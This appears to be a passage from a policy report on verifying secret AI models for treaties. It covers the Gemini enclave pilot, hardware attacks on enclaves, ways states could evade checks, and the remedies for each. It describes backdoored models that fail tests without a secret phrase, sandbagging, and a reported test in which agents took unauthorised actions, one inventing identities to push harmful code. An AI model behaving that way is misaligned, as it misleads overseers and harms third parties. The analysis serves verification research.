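Trask and colleagues set out a design in which each party approves all the code, can match the enclave's software to public source code, and checks the chip's report for itself. They acknowledge that the 2026 pilot did not fully meet any of these requirements.

The first difficulty was that Google's inference code contained custom operations, which AVERI accepted without being able to inspect them all or check them against the allow-list. Trask and colleagues don't say how much code was involved or what it did.

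AVERI had to rely on Google for that code, and on whatever limits the rest of the enclave placed on outgoing data. The hidden code could also have made Gemini refuse hazardous prompts that the public version would answer. There is no sign that Google did this, but AVERI could not have ruled it out by reading the code.

Google publishes the operating system's source code and the measurements that a genuine copy should produce. A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded a build Google had approved. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild it from the source and get the same file. To believe that the build came from the published source, AVERI had to trust Google and the outsiders who had validated Google's build process. This is still much better than a closed operating system, because AVERI could at least read the source that Google said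 it had used.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. **Google was therefore the model's owner, the host and the attestation verifier.** A host normally needs the chip maker's help to cheat an enclave's users, but a dishonest company in Google's position might not have needed it. Its verification service could have approved an ordinary machine as a genuine enclave, and AVERI would then have sent its prompts to a computer that Google could read.

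Nothing suggests that this happened, and Google had little to gain from reading a selection of safety prompts for an old budget model. But the arrangement weakens a claim in Google's announcement, where Isaac and colleagues write that Confidential Space lets them "cryptographically verify" that both the weights and the prompts stay private. The cryptography supports this only if the results from Google's verification service are accurate and the code that AVERI couldn't check did not leak the prompts.

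The two sides also took unequal risks. Google's weights stayed on its own cloud, on a machine whose attestation Google verified. AVERI and MLCommons sent the prompts they wanted to hide from Google to a machine that Google ran. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a developer can let an outsider test a model without handing over the weights than that an evaluator can keep its prompts secret from an untrustworthy developer.

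The 2024 rehearsal separated these roles better. Microsoft hosted the enclave, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the reports, and Anthropic supplied the model. If Google did the same with Gemini, it would have to send its weights to another company's cloud. Having AVERI check the hardware's signatures itself, as the design intends, would be a smaller change and wouldn't require moving the weights. Trask and colleagues say future work will return to these security improvements.

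### What the partners have not published

No public account gives Gemini's score, the number of prompts or the running time. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilot's methodology and findings, but it contains no test results. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written observations and some small-scale figures.

Even a published score would be hard to interpret without the number of prompts. If Gemini had given no harmful answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts, an evaluator could be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers to such prompts was below about 3%. With 1,000 prompts, the limit would be about 0.3%. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts, but AVERI used only an unspecified selection from the reserve set.

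The pilot also provides no new measurement of the enclave's speed. Trask and colleagues take their figure of less than 5% overhead from a 2023 NVIDIA article. Asad and Grunseid's tests showed that the slowdown depends heavily on the serving software, and no figure for Google's software is public.

Nobody reports comparing the weights in the enclave with those Google uses to serve its customers. Trask and colleagues describe how Google streamed the weights into the enclave, but they mention neither a registered hash of the weights nor any check of the public service. AVERI could have sent non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public API and compared the answers, but no public account mentions this. Such a test would probably have revealed a completely different model, but not a slightly altered one.

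The pilot therefore tested only the property claim. AVERI learned how a model answered its hidden prompts, but relied on Google's word that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Even if Google loaded exactly the weights it was serving to the public, its customers have no evidence that Google still uses those weights to answer them.

Almost everything known about the test comes from the people who took part. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work at Google, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined as an affiliation. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. Brundage has said AVERI took no payment for the work. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind. These connections are a reason to want an outside review of the next pilot, but the partners disclosed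 the weaknesses described above themselves, which makes their account of the setup more credible.

Unlike earlier tests, the pilot got Google's legal and security staff to agree to run a proprietary model on prompts they would never see, and it returned answers that AVERI could grade. If the enclave worked as intended, no developer has a copy of the prompts, so MLCommons can use them again.

### Private training data, medical scans and a government agreement

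OpenMined's software has also let outsiders study private training data. In a joint project, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hosted a dataset of more than 200,000 documents and let an outside evaluator search it for dangerous knowledge. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

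Most of the documents were ordinary web text. Mixed in with them was a non-public set from the UK AI Safety Institute with a lot of information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator used a keyword search that gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the dataset. EleutherAI knew which documents the search should find, so it could calculate the error rates:

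| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were correct | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search for influenza missed 43% of the relevant documents, and about four in five of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. With a real developer's data, the evaluator would have no answer key and might not notice such errors. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure a search method's accuracy on their own data first.

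The project protected the documents, but the data's owner could read the evaluator's program, so it was not double-blind. The evaluator also had to trust that the result was honest. A dishonest host could have deleted the incriminating documents before the search, or run a different program and reported its output. EleutherAI leaves it to future work to prove that the agreed search ran on the promised data.

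Medical researchers have a similar problem to AI evaluators, because hospitals can't freely share patients' scans and developers may not want to share their models. MedPerf, an open-source platform from MLCommons, tests medical AI models on data from several hospitals. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that since August 2026 MedPerf can run in Confidential Space, on the same type of Google Cloud machine as the Gemini pilot. Neither Google nor the other participants can see the scans or the model's code during a test.

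Researchers already use this system to test models that analyse brain tumours on scans from institutions in different countries. One model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, though Mitchell doesn't say whether either figure came from an enclave. A developer that tested the model only at the first institution would have greatly overestimated its accuracy at the second. MedPerf also separates roles better than the Gemini pilot did, because Google hosts the test but doesn't own the model being tested. The limits on rebuilding Confidential Space's operating system presumably still apply.

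*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, March 2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US agency NIST that works on testing AI. They plan to use PySyft and its successors for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, but the announcement contained no results.

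### Is coordination now the bottleneck?

Trask and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to double-blind tests is now the time people take to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code, rather than computing overhead. The 2024 rehearsal supports this, since people needed 27 minutes to prepare and approve a job that took about one minute to transfer and run. Participants also complained about having to deal with too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

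The argument is convincing for small models. Cloud companies offer confidential GPUs, and a model that fits on one of them can run at close to normal speed. A standard contract, a shared list of approved operations and automatic checks of the enclave's report could save both sides a lot of work, and more tests would mean more work saved. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028. AVERI, which supported the law, wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep and secure access for auditors.

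But the evidence for the claim is weak. The 2024 test used five rows of data and a tiny model, so the computing would take little time in any case. If a test ran for ten hours, 27 minutes of preparation would be about 4% of the total. The 2026 pilot should have produced much better evidence, since it involved real contracts and a real code review, but the partners haven't published how long the contracts or the review took.

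Some of the remaining obstacles are also technical. A better contract would not have let AVERI inspect all of Google's code. Model M would need several GPUs, and Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that large clusters of GPU enclaves may leak information about a model through the timing of messages between the GPUs. Coordination may be the bottleneck for another test of Flash-Lite, but for M the remaining engineering would take longer than the legal work.

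The table compares the completed projects by what they put at risk and what they left unverified. It leaves out the NIST agreement, under which no test has been reported yet.

| Pilot | Real or stand-in assets | Host | Which of the four claims it tested | What stayed on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined with staff of Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | Stand-ins: GPT-2 and five rows of CAMEL-bio | Microsoft Azure | None in earnest; it rehearsed a test of the property claim | The attestation services of Microsoft and NVIDIA |
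| EleutherAI and OpenMined | Non-public training data, with harmless agents in place of dangerous ones | EleutherAI | None; it asked what was in the training data | That the agreed search ran on the promised documents |
| MedPerf on confidential computing, 2026 | Real scans and medical models | Google Cloud | Property | Google's operating-system builds, and which version hospitals use afterwards |
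| AVERI's test of Gemini, 2026 | Real weights and reserved AILuminate prompts | Google Cloud | Property, with an unpublished result | Some of Google's code, its operating-system builds and attestation service, AVERI's grading, and the match with the public model |
| Singapore's test of Gemini, 2026 | Real weights and the institute's private prompts | Google Cloud | Property, with an unpublished result | The same dependence on Google, the unexplained grading, and the match with the public model |

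## Whether the checks would hold between rival states

Everyone who took part in the 2026 pilot wanted it to succeed, but a treaty between rival states also has to work when one of them secretly wants it to fail. How hard that is depends partly on what the two sides have to prove.

### Treaty rules and the claims they depend on

Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule for such a treaty. Each state would test its new leading models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and could deploy a model widely only after dealing with any unmanageable risk. Enforcing this rule for Model M would take all four kinds of claim: identity, property, deployment and continuity, though some other rules need fewer.

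| Rule | Claims it depends on | What a cheating state might try |
|---|---|---|
| No wide deployment without an agreed test | Identity, property, deployment, continuity | Test a safe version of M and deploy another |
| No model may score above a ceiling on test T | Identity, property | Make M fail on purpose, or hide a stronger model |
| Only registered models may be in service | Identity, deployment | Run an unregistered model on some of its machines |
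| No changes to a registered model without notice | Identity, continuity | Fine-tune M and keep reporting the old root |
| No training run above an agreed size | None of the four | Spread the run over many small data centres |

The rule on registered models suits the technology best because it requires no safety test. A registered root and attested serving would be enough to check compliance on every machine the state declares, provided the enclaves are secure. But a state could obey this rule and still serve a dangerous model if it registered the model first.

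A capability ceiling is much harder to enforce because it applies to every model the state has, including any it never mentions. The state also wants its models to score low, so a low score is weak evidence of compliance.

A rule can also be easy to verify without reducing the danger. Baker and colleagues note that even if both sides agree M scored below the limit, someone still has to show that a model scoring below it is safe enough.

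### When the prover is a state

Confidential computing mostly protects customers from an operator that might cut corners to save money. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) contrasts such an operator with a government that wants to train models in secret. The government may have had sole access to the machines long before any inspector arrived, may have influence over the chip makers, and can call on its intelligence services.

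An enclave's guarantee holds only if the host and the chip maker do not collude. How plausible that is depends on which country is the prover and whose chips it uses. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American. If the United States ran M on their chips, China would have to trust that Washington hadn't pressed one of them to certify a false key. If China ran its own model on American chips, collusion would be unlikely, but China might fear that the maker had built a backdoor into them to read its weights. If China used Chinese chips, the United States would have to worry about collusion.

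Gloria Z thinks states would probably refuse to rely only on chip makers based in one country. They could run test T on both an American and a Chinese chip, but M's weights and the questions would then be vulnerable to flaws in either.

### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

A state that holds the machines may be able to break the enclaves without the chip maker's help, because researchers with physical access have repeatedly defeated current ones. If the state hosts the test of its own model, the verifier has the most to lose from such an attack, because the state could read the test questions or produce a valid-looking report giving M any score it chose.

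The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built enclaves to keep out hostile software and have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. Customers therefore have to trust cloud companies to guard the machines. Under a treaty, the state that the verifier suspects would be guarding them. Newer research schemes built on these enclaves have the same weakness. PAL*M (2026), which uses Intel TDX and an H100 to attest properties of a model, excludes physical attacks from its guarantees, including swapping the GPU.

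In autumn 2025, two groups published attacks on Intel's SGX enclaves that worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue then extended one of them to newer Intel processors. According to SecurityWeek, the extended attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP and undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the CPU enclave. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and says it takes about three minutes. It requires control of the operating system, which a host already has. Google's 2026 pilot used the same kinds of hardware, TDX and an H100, in a data centre that Google guarded.

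Intel replied that its enclaves are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). After one of the earlier attacks, The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to run the servers in secure premises and choose cloud providers with independent physical security. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The chipmakers' position is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, whose provider secures its premises and has little reason to attack its own machines. It doesn't help a treaty verifier, because a state that planned to cheat would not protect the machines from its own attacks.

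In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* disclosed that someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD considers this attack out of scope too, but had already released firmware updates against it, starting in November 2025. A verifier could refuse any chip without the update.

Another attack, DDRop, has no such simple fix. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google took full control of virtual machines protected by TDX and could forge their attestation. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's chips. The equipment cost less than $200, and the attacker needed only brief physical access to the server and control of its software. Intel and AMD again said that the attack falls outside their threat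 models, the kinds of attack they designed the chips to resist.

One compromised machine can also endanger data meant for other machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the encrypted connections that clients open to enclaves. A client could check a genuine enclave's report and still send its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The attack works because a report identifies the software but not the machine's location. A state with thousands of servers might therefore need to break into only one.

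### Two assessments of enclaves for treaties

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was complying with an AI agreement. They write that testing a model securely and confirming that it is the one deployed are "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", but warn that existing hardware may not be secure enough for international use. In November 2024 they estimated that a working check that the same model was trained, tested and deployed would take one to four years to develop.

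Engineers have since removed one of the obstacles that Scher and Thiergart listed. NVIDIA's confidential mode then worked only with a single GPU, but it now works on a host with eight B200s, which can hold all of M. Scher and Thiergart worried more that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. Researchers have done much more testing since, and the results support that worry. If the chips' flaws turn out to be irreparable, Scher and Thiergart expect it could take several years to reach high confidence even in simple guarantees, such as that the evaluator tested the right model.

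Baker and colleagues avoid relying on enclaves alone. They propose six layers of verification, and confidential computing belongs to the first:

1. security features inside AI chips, including confidential computing and a start-up process that accepts only approved software
2. network taps that intercept the data AI chips send one another
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
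5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

They argue that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, so states could still verify compliance with the treaty if an enclave were compromised. The first layer could show what the chips are doing in the most detail, but it has severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers, and states might have to replace insecure chips.

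The layers are not fully independent, because the second and third both need computers that the two sides trust to analyse the data, and so share part of the first layer's problem. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers rely on people and need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

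### Remedies and how ready they are

Governments could make a test of M more trustworthy by strengthening the enclave or by doing without it. The estimates below of how many years each option needs to be ready are from Scher and Thiergart, November 2024.

| Remedy | Replaces or supports the enclave | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Supports it, by revealing or punishing physical interference | Still to be designed and manufactured for AI servers | Can't undo earlier tampering |
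| Separate security processor | Can replace the chip maker's attestation | Two to five years, though one version could be designed and tested in under two | Both sides must trust the new processor |
| Openly designed or jointly inspected chips | Support it, by giving it hardware both sides can examine | Open designs exist for small security chips, but not yet for a whole AI chip | Factories are hard to inspect |
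| Mutually trusted data centre | Replaces it for tests and reruns | Needs years of preparation | Deployed machines stay outside |
| Inspectors on site | Replace it by watching the test, or support it by guarding the machine | Could start soonest | They may leak secrets or see a staged version |

Enclosures and security processors are often proposed together. In the design Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the state has declared, and control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. The enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Because both states would vet the processor, neither would have to rely on NVIDIA's or Intel's assurances about what the AI chip was running. One version could be added to existing chips, so the states would not have to wait for a new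 generation.

But adding an enclosure to a machine the state has owned for a year doesn't show what the state did to it in that time. If somebody had already extracted the chip's signing key, the seal would protect a compromised machine. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* therefore treats custody as a separate kind of evidence, which chip makers don't supply. For M, that evidence would be a record of who had controlled the server since it left the factory, and proof that nobody had tampered with it. The verifier could also choose the server at random from ordinary commercial stock and have both sides guard it from then on.

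Inspecting the chip itself would go further, but scanning a finished chip to check that its circuits match the published design is still an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to do it. They also call for open designs for the parts that handle secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection. Gloria Z is more hopeful about open designs for these parts than for other hardware because projects such as OpenTitan have already produced open security chips, some of which are in commercial products. But an AI chip is far more complicated, and Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's confidential mode hard to examine because much of it is secret.

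An open design doesn't settle who creates the chip's secret key. One possible remedy is a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny, random differences between chips, so the maker wouldn't have to choose the secret and burn it in. Gloria Z considers trust in the maker's keys the biggest problem that still has no settled solution.

A mutually trusted data centre is a building in which both sides are confident that neither can steal the other's secrets. For M it wouldn't have to be large, since the weights fit on one eight-GPU host. Evaluators could also run tests there that are hard to arrange inside an enclave, such as fine-tuning M to see whether hidden abilities emerge. But because the state would bring M to the building, the verifier would still need evidence that the same weights were running elsewhere. Hashing M on arrival gives a reliable root for the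 tested copy, but the root of a deployed copy comes from a machine the state controls.

Using inspectors requires the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready, and suggest that inspectors could live at the site and have limited communication with home. Inspectors could replace the enclave by watching a test themselves, but they would have to see enough of M's code to know it was genuine, and might then learn things the developer wants to protect. Guarding the enclave would be a smaller task, since they would only have to watch the machine, not read its contents. It would also address the weakness that chip makers decline to fix. Until better chips exist, a current enclave guarded by both sides is probably the most practical way to test M, though guarding it would not protect against flaws or secret keys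 inside the chip.

### Undeclared models and the need to count chips

Even if these remedies let the verifier know for certain which weights every declared enclave was running, the state could still have copied M to another building or trained a stronger model that it never registered. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The five techniques for verifying a secret model address only the first task.

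Searching for the undeclared model would be almost hopeless because its weights are easy to hide. But running M for millions of people takes many advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can now train a model together. Inspectors would first use factory records and visits to record where the chips are, then use cameras to check that they stay there. How quickly a chip answers distant servers could also indicate its location, but anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake the answers.

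Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. Gloria Z points out that an attestation report covers one virtual machine, and the host could start a second one running another model. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of the work. At 10^17 operations per second, the hidden part would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the stricter training limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The same 100 GPUs could also run twelve copies of M.

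One way to detect hidden work is to give a GPU a timed calculation that it can finish by the deadline only if M's weights are already in its memory. This can reveal whether M has been swapped for something else, but it works less well against a second model running beside M. On the eight-GPU host, M leaves about 460 GB of memory free, and a state willing to handle fewer requests could put a smaller model there.

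Another way is to measure electricity, since every calculation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter would miss. The most that the energy readings allow, as a share of the machine's capacity, is:

hidden share ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation may need from r_low to r_high units of energy, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could need. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling, and C is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period. If the declared work uses half of the machine's capacity, each declared operation needs between 0.8 and 1.2 units, and each hidden one needs 0.4, then the first term is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.4, or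 0.5. The state could do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy it saved for hidden work equal to half of the machine's capacity.

The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. That sets a second limit of γ × (1 − h), where γ is how much faster the hidden work runs than the declared work. An NVIDIA A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ can be 2. If the declared 16-bit work fills half of the period, the machine can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations in the whole period.

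The smaller of the two limits applies. On A100s, the researchers calculated that hidden work could reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% with the most restrictions on the operator, including reruns of the declared work under known conditions. Even 5.9% of the capacity of Gloria Z's data centre would reach the MIRI limit in about 20 days.

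In a November 2026 preprint, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone are a weak check. Baker, who co-wrote the preprint, also co-wrote the proposal that made such sensors its third layer. The preprint's calculation assumes that the meter readings are genuine and that the declared work ran. Confirming that the work ran takes recomputation or a proof, so power sensors can't yet be used alone.

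Restrictions on networks are closer to being ready. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could introduce such limits in under a year. The limits would help enforce a rule on training, but they wouldn't stop a state from running an undeclared copy of M that it had already trained, since M fits inside a single group.

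Counting chips can therefore limit how widely a state uses an undeclared model, but can't rule out that one exists. The proposal by Baker and colleagues covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. One copy of M on a single server is far below that scale, but a small team could use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs of unusually capable AI in a country's economy or armed forces, but they expect cyber operations and AI research to be among the hardest uses to detect.

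### Changes after the test and abilities the test misses

A perfect check would detect any change to M's weights on a declared machine, so a state that wanted a modified M would copy it, then fine-tune and run the copy on an undeclared machine. M could also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. If someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools, it may succeed at tasks it failed during the test. The score would still be accurate for the original test, but that test would be outdated, so a treaty should set a date by which each model must be retested.

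The test may also have been wrong from the start. Scher and Thiergart list several reasons why evaluators underestimate a model. They may lack time or access, or overlook a whole category of risk. Some risks appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. These problems affect honest developers too.

A dishonest state could also train M to fail questions about pathogens unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. This would work even if the evaluator's questions stayed hidden, because the state would only need to know their topic, which the treaty would probably name. M's weights would still match the registered root, the enclave would sign the low score, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that M produced the answers, and recomputation would give the same answers. A model might also underperform without being trained to if it recognised the test, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*.

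Evaluators have a better chance of finding such abilities if they can fine-tune M or study its internal activity. That takes more access than asking a fixed set of questions, and the two sides would have to agree on much more code before running it in an enclave. For this work, Scher and Thiergart lean towards inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre. Their list of needed tools also includes proof that a test has brought out a model's full ability, but they warn that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Better hardware won't solve this problem. It affects a capability ceiling more than any other rule in the table, because a ceiling depends entirely on believing a low score.

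### Willingness to be checked

Most of these remedies require governments and companies to give more outsiders access. Recent events suggest that even friendly parties find this difficult. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic offers this model only to selected US organisations because of what it can do in cybersecurity and biology. A year earlier, the company had given the institute models at several stages of development and information about its internal security.

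The institute had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, although access to it was restricted too. The institute gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, but a human rejected it. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber tests.

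Neither side has said that their cooperation is over, and Ticong found no public explanation for why the company treated Mythos 5.1 differently. It is therefore unclear whether an enclave would have changed the decision. An enclave can ease fears that weights or test questions will leak, but not a reluctance to have a foreign government judge the model. A sealed machine is also poorly suited to a test that deliberately lets agents use the internet.

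Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict evaluators' access because of security concerns. Their framework for safer access, produced with Google's support, covers testing companies and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators. Evaluators from a rival government would be even harder to accommodate. But governments do want to examine each other's models. Since 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been responsible for assessing adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It can do much of that without permission when a model is openly available, but not when the weights are secret.

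Other developments in September 2026 were more encouraging. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators resemble on-site inspectors, and their work could show how much an outsider can observe without learning trade secrets. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Both commitments concern American companies at home, and a company could withdraw from either.

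The United States also announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two governments could first discuss verification in talks like these, but neither the dialogue nor the channel obliges either side to open a model to the other. A treaty could set consequences for refusal. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear agreements inspectors may presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and the same presumption could apply to a state that refused a test of M. They also note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led governments to cooperate quickly and deeply, so governments' willingness to cooperate may change faster than hardware can.

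### Two readings of the pilots

The pilots can be seen as a first step towards agreements that states could enforce. Baker and colleagues call for such trials, arguing that this work will determine whether governments that one day want verification have a few immature options or many tested ones. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification methods have helped bring about past international agreements. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep improving enclaves. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use or plan to use them for private AI services, and Gloria Z hopes that treaty inspectors could reuse much of what those companies build.

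On the other reading, the pilots tested cooperating parties and provide little evidence about adversaries. AVERI accepted code it couldn't inspect and an attestation service run by Google, the model's owner. Those concessions were reasonable with Google, but a rival state could have used either one to cheat. No completed pilot was between rival governments, and nobody reports trying to break the enclave during a test. Gloria Z also acknowledges that a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state. Commercial demand may therefore fund faster enclaves and better audit software, but never tamper-proof servers or chips that foreigners can inspect.

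The first reading fits the software and procedures. A method for approving code or limiting what leaves the enclave is useful whoever the two parties are, and practice between friendly parties improves it. The second reading fits the hardware, because a machine that nobody has attacked gives little evidence of whether it would withstand an attack. A future pilot could provide that evidence by giving the host's role to a skilled team with full physical access and asking it to steal the questions or forge M's score.
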